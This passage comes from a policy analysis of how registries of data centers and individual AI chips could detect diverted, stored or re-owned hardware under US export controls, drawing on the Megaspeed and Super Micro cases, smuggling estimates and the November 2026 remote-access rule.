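The Chinese lenders came closest to keeping a facility record, because a lender wants to know what its collateral is and where it is. Their records show Blackwell hardware at the Shanghai site by late 2025, about a year before Bloomberg reported it. But an export control agency can't count on this source. Companies that buy hardware with their own money leave no loan filing, and China could restrict access to the documents now that they have proved embarrassing.

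### What Congress learned in December

Lawmakers questioned Nvidia's leaders under oath during the first week of December, and the answers mostly showed how little the company had worked out. Chief executive Jensen Huang could not recall or did not know how many AI chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, whether Megaspeed had subsidiaries or why the sales had stopped, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). The Republican majority, which wrote the summary, was not trying to flatter him. The head of a company that size may not know such details offhand, but someone at Nvidia should have been able to supply them.

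It isn't clear who at Nvidia was responsible for export compliance and checks on customers. Jensen Huang pointed to the general counsel, Tim Teter. A day later, Teter told lawmakers that "it really wasn't him", according to Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, quoted in *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026).

Teter's interview also made the timeline less certain. The joint statement from Commerce and Justice said Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but Teter said he gave the instruction to block sales in October, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). Both could be true if the first step covered only some sales. A chip registry would help to settle this because it would record the date and serial numbers of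 any transfer between June and October.

More importantly for tracking, Teter indicated that Nvidia may not have told server makers about its sales block. Nvidia sells chips to companies such as Gigabyte, which build the servers and deal with many of the final customers, so a block they don't know about can stop Nvidia's direct sales but leave indirect ones open. If they didn't hear about the 2025 block either, this might help explain the Indonesian subsidiary's imports in 2026. A shared registry could have refused to record a new transfer to Megaspeed, whichever company was selling.

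Teter also said that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to confirm the location of up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. His view has some merit, because fifty chips are fewer than one rack holds, and among 136,000 they could easily be spares or a clerical error. But smugglers can move chips in small lots, and a company that ignores every gap of 50 could lose a rack's worth in two shipments. A registry would need a rule for when an unexplained gap requires an inspection, and it should probably add up repeated small gaps at the same customer.

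When Teter asked BIS enforcement officials about the Megaspeed investigation in 2025, they told him it would be "highly unusual" to share details of an ongoing case. They had good reason to be careful with a supplier that might itself come under scrutiny. But as a result, there was no routine way to combine BIS's suspicions with Nvidia's sales data and the server makers' customer addresses.

Senators from both parties questioned Jensen Huang about the Megaspeed sales at a hearing on December 3 (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The next day, two House chairmen released the transcript of his earlier interview and called for export control legislation before the end of the year (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026, *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*).

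Some of the most useful evidence may still be in the Commerce Department's files. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang says in Nvidia's defense that the company didn't know, and that a Republican senator has demanded the department's letters to Nvidia. If those letters don't specifically warn about Megaspeed, they strengthen the case for giving suppliers and officials a shared record. If they do, Nvidia had the information it needed, and another database might not have changed what it did.

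## Chips that are moved, stored or rebuilt into clusters elsewhere

Public evidence doesn't show whether tens of thousands of Megaspeed's chips are in boxes, in another company's building or in China. Supporters of facility registries and supporters of chip registries disagree most directly about cases like this. A facility registry should show that a site has lost computing power, while a chip registry should show which chips are gone. How soon either registry would show the change depends on reporting dates, thresholds and whether the chips are switched on.

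### Five thousand chips, month by month

A hypothetical company runs 20,000 B300s at a registered site, using about 44 megawatts of IT power. In early February it removes 5,000 of them, or about 70 racks. It stores the racks in a warehouse for four months and starts running them at a smaller site in June. The 5,000 chips have the computing power of about 12,600 H100s. At half their peak 8-bit speed, they could perform 10²⁴ operations, the draft treaty's limit for training runs, in 22 hours.

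In this example, the country has a facility registry with the Warner bill's 25-megawatt threshold. Companies report quarterly, as BIS proposed in 2024, and each report arrives in the month after the quarter ends. The new site draws 13 to 15 megawatts in total, so its operator does not have to register it. The country also has a chip registry and pings every chip weekly. The company does not tell the chip registry about the move.

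| Month | Where the 5,000 chips are | Facility registry | Chip registry without pings | Weekly pings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Registered site | 20,000 chips, 44 megawatts | 20,000 chips at the site's address | 20,000 replies |
| February | Warehouse | No change | No change | 15,000 replies; 5,000 chips silent |
| March | Warehouse | No change | No change | 5,000 chips silent |
| April | Warehouse | New report: 15,000 chips, 33 megawatts | No change | 5,000 chips silent |
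| May | Warehouse | No change | No change | 5,000 chips silent |
| June | New site | No change; no entry for the new site | No change | Replies only if the chips are online |
| July | New site | New report: still 15,000 chips | No change | Replies only if the chips are online |

Pings give the earliest warning, within a week of the removal. The facility registry doesn't reflect the removal until April, and then it shows officials only a smaller number, not where the chips went. The chip registry does worst when it relies on paperwork alone, because it would list the chips at their old address until somebody files a report.

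Small changes to the example would make the facility registry slower or useless. The Warner bill calls for annual reports, so the government might not learn of the removal for almost two years. If the company filled the empty racks with new B300s before the end of March, its report would still list 20,000 chips. The company could also take 1,250 chips from each of four sites of that size and combine them at the new one. Each of the four would then report about 6% fewer chips, a drop that retiring broken equipment could easily explain.

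June is the most important month, because the chips become a working cluster again. If the new site is 50 kilometres from the old one and the chips are online, their replies will probably fit the old address, since officials can't reliably tell one building from another by ping. Officials would see 5,000 chips stop replying and then start again, as they might after a long repair. The facility registry would still show 15,000 chips at the old site, and only the mismatch between that count and the replies would suggest that the other 5,000 had gone somewhere else.

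The new site might instead be in a country that keeps no registry. The original country's facility registry would show the same 15,000 chips as before, and its officials would have no power to make the foreign operator declare anything. The chip registry would be the only official record that could include the new address. If the company reported the export truthfully, officials would know where the chips went.

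If the company doesn't report the move, detecting it depends on whether the chips reply. If a landmark server in the new country gets a reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 kilometres of it, which would usually be strong evidence that the chip has left its home country. A slow reply to a landmark at home is much weaker evidence, because a bad connection could also cause it. But a company that wants to hide the move has little reason to let the chips reply. The lack of replies that began in February would then continue through June, and officials couldn't tell from either record that the chips had gone from a warehouse shelf to a training run.

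### What an unanswered ping means

A chip fails to reply to a server's pings when it has no power or no connection. It may be in storage, at a repair shop, broken, or running at a site its holder keeps offline. The server gets the same result in each case.

The way chips stop reporting helps to rule out some explanations. A network fault usually affects a whole building and ends within hours or days. Chips tend to break one at a time, in different racks. If 70 complete racks stop reporting on the same afternoon and stay silent for a month, somebody has almost certainly switched them off deliberately. But the pattern would look the same whether the owner was waiting for a new building or had sold the racks to a forbidden buyer.

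Some chips never respond for a harmless reason, such as being kept as spares. If the company in the example kept spares at the 2% rate that Lenovo recommends, it would have 400 of them. A gap of 5,000 chips would still stand out, but the loss of one 72-chip rack might not. Officials could exclude the known spares only if the registry listed them by serial number.

How suspicious silence is depends on how common it is among chips that nobody has diverted. Suppose that 1% of large batches of chips have gone to forbidden buyers and that all of these are silent. If 5% of the lawful batches are silent too, the chance that a silent batch is a diversion is:

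0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17%

That is about one in six, and officials could reasonably visit every silent batch. If 20% of the lawful batches are silent, the chance falls to about one in 21. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones. But the calculation shows that lawful storage makes smuggling harder to find, even if the amount of smuggling stays the same.

### Lawful stock that draws no power

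Lawful storage has probably grown in 2026, because companies are buying chips faster than they can power them. Amazon is the best-documented case. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) describes internal emails, seen by Business Insider, in which Amazon's cloud division expected to take about $5 billion worth of GB300 racks in August and roughly $3 billion more every month for the foreseeable future. Some of its US sites don't have enough power to run them, so Amazon keeps racks in "intermediary" warehouses until the sites are ready.

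Epoch AI's construction costs imply about $50,000 of hardware per B300, so the August deliveries would have been around 100,000 chips. It isn't clear how many of these went into storage. One Amazon team complained in the emails that it had no clear forecast for installing them all. Amazon defended keeping finished racks in a warehouse as "best business practice", and a company that can't be sure of its next delivery has a good reason to buy early.

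Microsoft has the same problem as Amazon. In 2025 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that a company without buildings close to power could have chips "sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", according to Techzine's *Satya Nadella*. Outsiders can't easily measure such a stock, since companies dispute even estimates of how many chips they have installed. eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* reports that The Guardian, using internal documents, put Microsoft's total at about 2.2 million in mid-2026, and that Microsoft called the estimate inaccurate.

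A registry with a threshold based on power would miss chips in storage. 100,000 B300s need about 220 megawatts of IT power when running but none in crates, and the building that holds them uses no more electricity than any other warehouse. A threshold in operations per second wouldn't necessarily cover them either. The 2024 BIS proposal counted only networked machines, and racks in storage aren't networked.

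Fortune (2025) described a four-storey data center in Santa Clara, California, with empty halls, 12 megawatts available for immediate lease and room to expand to 48. A registry based on a building's potential power supply could list that site even while it held no AI chips, and omit a warehouse that stored 100,000 of them.

The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues avoids both errors by counting chips in the same place as one cluster, whether or not they are running. Seven B300s in a storeroom would be enough to require a declaration. A domestic registry could use the same rule with a higher threshold, such as 5,000 AI chips per address, which would cover the example warehouse from February onward. It would also cover distributors and server makers, which hold large stocks for short periods and would need simpler forms.

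Officials can also use rental prices to judge whether storing chips makes sense. The journalist 龙 reports in *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰* that renting a B200, the chip before the B300, cost about $6.01 an hour in October 2026, about 40% more than at the low point in January. At that rate, storing 5,000 chips for four months means giving up about $88 million in rent, before subtracting running costs. An owner with empty, powered racks would rarely accept such a loss. Officials who learn of a large stored batch could therefore start by asking whether its owner had anywhere to plug it in.

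That test becomes weaker when demand falls. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports a sudden surplus in recent weeks. Sellers who can't find buyers will have boxed servers for reasons unrelated to power or smuggling, and they will lose less by leaving them boxed than they would when demand is high.

### Servers that were supposed to be in storage

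Requiring owners to declare what they have in storage would be the simplest remedy, but it would be vulnerable to false declarations of the kind alleged in the largest US chip-smuggling prosecution. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, a Californian server maker, over sales to a Southeast Asian company that the indictment calls Company-1. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Its paperwork listed it as the end user, but prosecutors say many of the servers went to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

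Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips. At that average price, the servers diverted in those few weeks contained about 16,000 chips. That is more than three times as many as in the invented example, and all of them could have left between two quarterly reports.

The manufacturer audited Company-1's storage in August 2025, and a Commerce Department officer did an end-use check in December. Prosecutors say that by then the real servers were in China and non-working copies had replaced them. Someone who counted boxes and compared labels could therefore have confirmed a wrong record.

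A facility registry based on power would not have listed the warehouse. A chip registry would have listed Company-1 as the holder and the warehouse as the approved location, repeating the false account in the paperwork. The chips would not have responded to pings, but neither would real servers in boxes. From these records, the officer would have known which chips to look for but not whether they were there.

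Switching on a sample would have settled it. A genuine chip can sign a message with its own key, and a copy can't. If a fraction f of the chips is missing and an inspector tests n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is roughly:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If every chip is missing, one test will reveal it. If a tenth are missing, 29 tests give a 95% chance of detecting it, and if only 1% are missing, the same chance requires about 300. The inspector has to choose the sample. The warehouse may be unsuitable for testing. GB300 racks, for instance, use liquid cooling, so the inspector might have to send sealed trays to a working data center.

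Site records could also have revealed a problem with the orders. The indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, says Company-1 "did not have the capacity to store or use" the quantities it was buying. Running 80,000 chips of the types involved would take more than 100 megawatts. If the countries where Company-1 operated had kept registries of data centers and their tenants, and those registries showed no site that large for Company-1, Commerce would have had a reason to question the orders well before December 2025. This is a good argument for a facility registry, even though the chips in this case were never in a data center. But this check wouldn't catch a buyer with enough spare space to make its orders look reasonable.

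Ting-Wei Sun, one of the three defendants and a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer", pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The indictment had accused him of making false statements to the Commerce officer during the December inspection. A judge will sentence him in September 2027, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

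The case against the others is unproven. Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty. Rubenfeld (2026), in *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, reports that Liaw's trial will not begin before March 2027 because the company received a grand jury subpoena that could produce documents useful to his defense. Ruei-Tsang Chang, the third person charged, has yet to come before a judge.

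Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself. In August the company denied that the executives now running it had known of the scheme. Fortune (2026) reported that the company dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company policy after an internal investigation, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission has asked it for documents about customers. A trial might reveal when each shipment left and what Super Micro's records showed at the time. That would be much better evidence of how quickly a registry would have to work than an invented example.

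### How much hardware moves

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about 50 times the size of the move in the example. It is roughly a third of China's total AI computing power but only 3% of the world's, so a worldwide registry could account for 97% of all AI computing power and still miss everything smuggled into China.

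The estimate combines two calculations. One starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say have left lawful supply chains. These allegations add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces the total for claims that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then increases it for cases that nobody has detected:

smuggled total ≈ alleged total × share that is true and reached China ÷ share detected

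The share detected has by far the largest effect on the result. Epoch AI uses a median of 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, though a note in the same report gives the top of the range as 60%. If every allegation were true, the total would be about 350,000 with 80% detected and 2.8 million with 10% detected. Epoch AI says it can't confidently choose between those two rates based on the available evidence.

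The allegations also come mostly from two cases. Super Micro accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for 111,000, together almost 90% of the total. The Megaspeed figure comes from the gap between the 136,000 chips it imported and the equivalent of about 86,000 that Nvidia cataloged at its sites. Some of the missing 50,000 may be in storage, so Epoch AI's model allows the number diverted to be as low as zero.

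The other calculation starts from the market for smuggled chips inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, and it generally assumes that each handles about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the calculation based on allegations.

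| Estimate | Chips smuggled in 2024 | H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | No estimate |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS estimate | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Epoch AI modelled its market calculation on the one that Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made for CNAS, a Washington think tank, and Aqib Zakaria projected the CNAS figure forward for the newsletter ChinaTalk. If Grunewald and Fist misjudged how much a typical seller handles, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction. Epoch AI reached a higher total partly because it assumed that more of the smuggled chips were recent, powerful models.

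New cases will keep changing the numbers. Most export control investigations take years, the lawyer David Rybicki told Gerut (2026) in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, so some diversions from 2025 may not become public until 2028 or later. This autumn, US authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company over more than $300 million worth of servers allegedly sent to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

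Customs officers intercept only a small part of the smuggled chips. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that on October 15, 2026, officers found 30 servers with advanced AI chips in the free trade zone of Malaysia's main airport. The shipping documents described the servers as electric components. The shipment had come from one Asian country and was bound for another without the permit that Malaysia has required since 2025. Officials linked it to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June in which they seized 72 servers.

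If each server held eight chips, a common number, the two seizures took about 800 chips, or 0.3% of Epoch AI's median estimate of 280,000 for 2025. Neither kind of record would have flagged the October shipment while it was at the airport, because the free trade zone isn't a data center and crated chips can't respond to pings. The officers found the servers by inspecting the cargo. Immediately afterward, a chip registry would have let them trace the serial numbers to the last registered holder. Malaysian officials have not said where the chips came from.

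Many shipments are much smaller. The 50 that C4ADS (2026) traced were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000, which is less than the price of one server in the October seizure. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It says its totals almost certainly understate the problem. No practical facility registry would cover holdings this small, so a government that worries about them needs chip records or better customs inspections.

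### Notices, seals and deadlines

Several rules could make it easier to track chips that are moved or stored. The draft treaty would require 14 days' notice before a move. Registries could also seal crates, require owners to declare stored chips, or set a deadline by which every chip must reply to a ping or pass an inspection. The table applies each rule to the 5,000 chips.

| Rule | What officials would learn | What it could miss |
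|---|---|---|
| 14 days' notice of a move | In January, that the chips are going to the warehouse | A move that the company doesn't report |
| Storage declaration | In February, the warehouse's address, the serial numbers and the expected date of use | A false declaration |
| Seals on the crates | At the next visit, whether anyone has opened them | Missing or fake contents at the time of sealing |
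| 90-day deadline | By early May, whether the company can still produce the chips | A move between two checks |

A notice requirement would mainly collect information from honest companies, but it would also make enforcement easier. Officials who found a company's chips at an unreported address could penalize the company without proving that it meant to divert them. The burden on companies would depend on how often they move hardware. A cloud company sending a faulty tray for repair can't wait two weeks for permission, so the rule would need an exception for small numbers of chips.

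Storage declarations would make silence a better sign of diversion. In the earlier calculation, where 20% of lawful batches were silent, only one silent batch in 21 was a diversion. If owners declared nine-tenths of the lawful silent batches as stored and inspectors confirmed this, about one in three of the remaining silent batches would be a diversion. Inspectors would have to confirm the declarations because Company-1 also said that its servers were in storage.

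Seals could make that confirmation quicker. The best time to apply them is at the factory, or after an inspector has tested a sample, because a seal can't show whether a crate's contents were already wrong when it was sealed. On later visits, an inspector could then check the seals and open a few crates instead of testing 300 chips each time.

A deadline limits how long a chip can go unseen. If chips are removed at random times between checks, a 90-day deadline means officials learn of a removal after 45 days on average, and a 30-day deadline cuts that to 15 days. But the shorter deadline triples the number of inspections for boxed stock. In the example, the company could show its chips to an inspector in early May and start them at the new site in June. Under the 90-day deadline, it would not have to account for them again until early August, about two months after they became a working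 cluster.

The June text of the Chip Security Act has no such deadline. Commerce could write one into its rules, but BIS would need people to follow up on the chips that missed it. Gerut reports that the Trump administration has asked Congress for 1,077 positions at BIS in fiscal 2027, which would double the export control workforce. Inspecting large lawful stocks might take relatively few visits, because one inspector can check tens of thousands of chips at a single Amazon warehouse.

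Nvidia could supply some of the missing evidence now by publishing what share of the chips covered by its Fleet Intelligence software had been silent for more than 7, 30 and 90 days, and why. Those figures would leave out chips not yet installed, so a trial would need to include some warehouses. Its organisers could secretly move a few hundred chips and measure how long officials took to find out and how many innocent owners they questioned in the process. If 1% of lawful chips stayed silent past 90 days, a registry of a million chips would have about 10,000 to follow up. At 10% it would have 100,000, and a deadline would probably be of little use until BIS had storage declarations and seals in place.

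## Changes of owner, operator or user when no chip moves

Another company can take control of a chip while the chip continues to answer every ping from its approved address. Storage declarations, seals and deadlines don't help with this, because the chip hasn't moved. Some of these changes may already require permission under US export law. It defines a "transfer (in-country)" as a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, so a company can transfer a chip without moving it.

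How much a chip registry or a facility registry helps depends on what has changed.

### Five ways control can change

Suppose a site in Malaysia holds 20,000 B300s. One company owns the chips, another runs the building, and a third leases the servers and rents out some of the computing time. The table shows the result of five changes, assuming every company reports honestly.

| Change | Chip record | Location check | Facility registry |
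|---|---|---|---|
| The owner sells the chips where they stand | New holder, once buyer and seller report | Same place | New owner at the next filing; same chip count |
| Someone buys the company that owns the chips | No change | Same place | No change, unless there is a field for the parent or beneficial owner |
| A new company takes over the site | No change | Same place, perhaps after a short silence | New operator at the next filing |
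| A new tenant leases the servers | No change, unless holders must declare users | Same place | New tenant, if the registry lists tenants |
| A new customer rents computing time over the internet | No change | Same place | No change, unless cloud companies must report large customers |

A chip registry works best when the chips themselves are sold, because both buyer and seller have to report the sale. If someone instead buys all the shares of the company that holds the chips, that company still holds every chip. An official who looked up a serial number would find the same company name and have no reason to ask who now controls the company.

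A change of operator matters because the operator controls the doors, the cameras and the repair staff, and inspectors have to deal with it. The operator neither owns nor uses the chips, and a chip record usually has no field for it.

Tenants and remote customers differ mainly in how quickly they change. A tenant usually signs for months or years, while a cloud customer can start and stop within an hour. The company running the building may not know who those customers are, though the cloud company at least knows which account paid the bill.

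Most of these changes are lawful, and some are very large. xAI built the Colossus 1 data center in 2024 to train its own models. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and the site's user is now Anthropic, a competing AI developer. A registry entry from January 2026 would still have the right address, but the wrong parent company and user. The user would matter most to someone worried about very large training runs.

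### Chinese-owned buyers in California

On November 25, 2026, a CBS News investigation, *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*, found that at least two of Nvidia's Californian customers have Chinese owners. C4ADS did the analysis at CBS News's request, according to *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (Deutscher, 2026).

One of the companies is RiCloud AI, a data center firm in San Jose. Its parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is based in Shenzhen and listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Faisal (2026), in *CBS Investigation*, reports that RiCloud became an Nvidia partner about 10 weeks after it was incorporated, and that Nvidia's filings classify sales to it as domestic. A chip record would probably have looked domestic too, with an American company as the holder. A field for the ultimate parent would have shown the link to Shenzhen, which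 in this case was available in corporate filings.

This year RiCloud agreed to lease 300 B300 servers for $120 million to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company previously known for importing whisky. If each server has eight chips, the lease covers 2,400 chips. Renting that many of the older B200s for a year at October's market rate would also cost roughly $120 million. Agencia made a profit of $609,000 last year, according to Deutscher, which would cover less than two days of that rent.

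Agencia may have raised money for the lease, or it may plan to rent the servers to others. A registry with a tenant field would correctly list Agencia, but an official would still have to ask who would use the chips. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 2,400 B300s could reach the draft treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ operations in about two days.

The other company, Aivres, builds servers and used to share the name of its Chinese parent, Inspur. Kommersant's *CBS* (2026) explains that Aivres changed its name after the United States blacklisted Chinese companies in the Inspur group in March 2023. Aivres itself is not on the blacklist. As with Megaspeed's affiliates, a registry that matched companies by name could have missed its link to Inspur.

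Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion worth of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including about $3 billion worth of computers with Blackwell chips, according to trade records that The New York Times analyzed. Kommersant names the recipients as Megaspeed and Aolani, two companies in Malaysia that provide AI cloud services to Alibaba. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that some of the Chinese-owned companies leased or sold chips to others in the region.

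CBS News also examined Topmost, a server reseller reportedly linked to a California businessman whom prosecutors recently charged with smuggling chips. Because the link is to a person rather than a parent company, only a beneficial owner field could record it, and only if he controlled Topmost.

These findings are evidence of gaps in ownership records, but they do not prove smuggling. US authorities have not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of any violation, and the investigation does not accuse Nvidia of one. Export controls apply when chips leave the United States. *Remote Access Security Act*, by the data center services company Introl, notes that these controls do not stop a Chinese cloud company from buying controlled chips for a data center on American soil. Officials would therefore have learned about RiCloud from an accurate ownership field, but that would not have given them a reason to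 block the purchase. To block such purchases, the United States would also need a rule on domestic sales.

### Renting what a company can't buy

For years, US export rules mostly did not cover remote use. BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that the rules did not apply to providing computing power through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips located abroad even if shipping those chips to it would have required a licence.

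INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, gained access to Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation that traced the supply chain from Nvidia through Aivres to a company in Jakarta, which operated 32 racks of GB200s for INF Tech. Lawyers said the arrangement was legal. A ping would have correctly placed the chips in Indonesia, where they were supposed to be, and a chip record would have correctly named their Indonesian holder, but neither would have shown that INF Tech was using them.

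Before the November 2026 rule, exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company whose ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, even if the company was elsewhere. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), extends similar treatment to data centers that serve such companies remotely. If a data center takes on a large Chinese customer after its chips arrive, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a licence. Morrison Foerster points out that this applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale.

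The rule sets the threshold at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For a B300 in 4-bit arithmetic, this gives:

15,000 × 4 = 60,000

Access to more than about 200 B300s would therefore exceed the threshold. That many chips would fit in three racks and draw about 0.4 megawatts, less than the EU's reporting threshold and far less than the thresholds in either U.S. Senate bill. A facility registry designed for large buildings could miss a small site that needs a licence because of a single customer.

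The threshold also applies across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance their workloads and copy data between them as a single system. Officials applying it would need to know about the network between buildings as well as the chips in each. They would also need to know what the computing is used for, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies.

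Data centers that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, 2026, to get a licence if they want to continue. Their applications could give BIS its first official list of foreign data centers with large Chinese customers, although the list would leave out any that didn't apply. Some operators may dispute that they did anything wrong before November. They can cite the 2009 opinion, and Morrison Foerster calls several of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable.

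The rule may already be making ownership records less accurate. Deutscher cites a CNBC report that companies have put an "unusually high" number of Nvidia chips up for sale since the announcement, including thousands of B300s. The sellers apparently meant them for data centers that Chinese companies use. If some of these chips are sold without being moved, they will change owners with no shipment for customs officers to notice. A registry that relies on quarterly reports would be least accurate just after a major rule change, when officials most need to know who owns the chips.

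Nvidia has reportedly told Dell and Super Micro to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. This may limit further shipments of chips there, but it does not affect who rents the chips already installed.

### The bills on remote access

Congress has considered remote access separately from chip tracking. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend the export control law to remote access. In June, lawmakers were still calling cloud access a loophole. Representatives Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) and John Moolenaar (Republican) then introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to the news agency IANS in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

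Neither is among the three chip bills that negotiators were preparing to add to the defense bill in early December. For now, oversight of these changes depends mostly on the BIS rule. Moolenaar called it "an important step" in a statement from the Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). But a later administration could withdraw the rule, as the Trump administration did with the AI diffusion rule, whereas repealing a law would take another vote in Congress.

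Voluntary reports would help most when a cloud company already has suspicions but worries that reporting them would break a promise of confidentiality. They wouldn't give officials a full list of users, since a company would report only what it noticed. In an Atlantic Council essay, Conklin recommends that BIS itself monitor, through screening and end-use checks, which foreign companies use the computing power of tracked chips. Monitoring use is the right aim, but it would add a lot of work for an agency already short of staff.

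Companies would probably resist a list of who uses chips more strongly than they have resisted location checks. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes a September letter in which industry groups objected to a bill about where chips are, arguing that even the appearance of tighter government control would do harm. A list of users would reveal far more about customers' business, and a rival could learn from it how much computing power a developer was renting.

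### Fields that would record a change of control

A registry could cover all five changes with a few extra fields, most of which suit a site entry better than a chip record:

- The company that owns the chips, with its country and registration number.
- Its ultimate parent company, the location of the parent's headquarters, and any beneficial owner.
- The site's operator, with the same details about its parent and beneficial owner.
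- Each tenant or remote customer above a set size, with its parent, the amount of computing power and the start and end dates.
- The date of each change and the date when the registry learned of it.

The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP would be sensible for tenants and customers, because companies abroad already have to watch for it. It would also keep the list short. A site with 20,000 B300s could have at most about 100 customers with more than 200 chips each at once, and many large sites have only one or two customers.

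The dates are necessary because TPP measures speed, not the total amount of work. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 200 B300s would need about 23 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a customer could reach that total by renting them for a month but not for an afternoon. A regulator concerned about training could leave out short rentals, but it would have to add up repeated ones by the same customer.

Much of this information should already exist. The BIS rule requires data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in China. Reporting the results to a registry might therefore add only a modest cost for them. The cost would be higher for American sites with no foreign customers, which may never have had to investigate their customers.

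The deadline for reporting a change matters almost as much as the fields. Suppose tenants change at random times, once every two years on average. If an entry describes the position t years ago, the chance that it now names the wrong tenant is:

1 − e^(−t/2)

These estimates assume that the owner, operator or user in an entry changes every two years on average, and that every company reports honestly. Under the Warner bill's annual timetable, the latest information would be between one and two years old, and about half the entries would be wrong at any moment. With quarterly reports that arrive a month after the quarter ends, about 10% would be wrong. If companies had to report each change within 14 days, about 2% would be wrong. The two-year average is invented, but reporting each change when it happens would leave fewer wrong entries at any realistic rate of change.

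A 14-day reporting deadline would be too long for cloud customers who stay for a week and too short for some takeovers, where the buyer may need more time to work out its new structure. A workable rule might require notice of the sale within 14 days and allow another month for the full ownership details. Cloud companies could file a monthly list of customers who exceeded the threshold.

### Why an honest registrar can get the owner wrong

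Ownership is harder to check than an address because it depends on legal rights that nobody can see by visiting the site. Even the definition causes trouble. Many countries' ownership registers ask for anyone with more than 25% of a company. Imagine that a family owns 60% of one company, which owns 60% of a second, which owns 60% of a third, which holds the chips. Multiplying the stakes gives the family:

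0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6%

By that calculation the family is below the cutoff, even though it can outvote everyone else at each step. Registrars could reasonably disagree about whether to list the family, depending on whether they count voting control or multiply the shares. If five unrelated investors each own 20%, there may be no beneficial owner to list, although any three of them could control the company together.

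Someone can also control a company without owning shares in it. A lender may have the right to replace the directors if the company misses a payment, and a customer that provides nearly all of the company's income may be able to dictate what it does. Neither arrangement appears in a share register. A registrar could ask to see loan agreements and major contracts, but lawyers would have to read them, and who controls the company may still be a matter of judgement.

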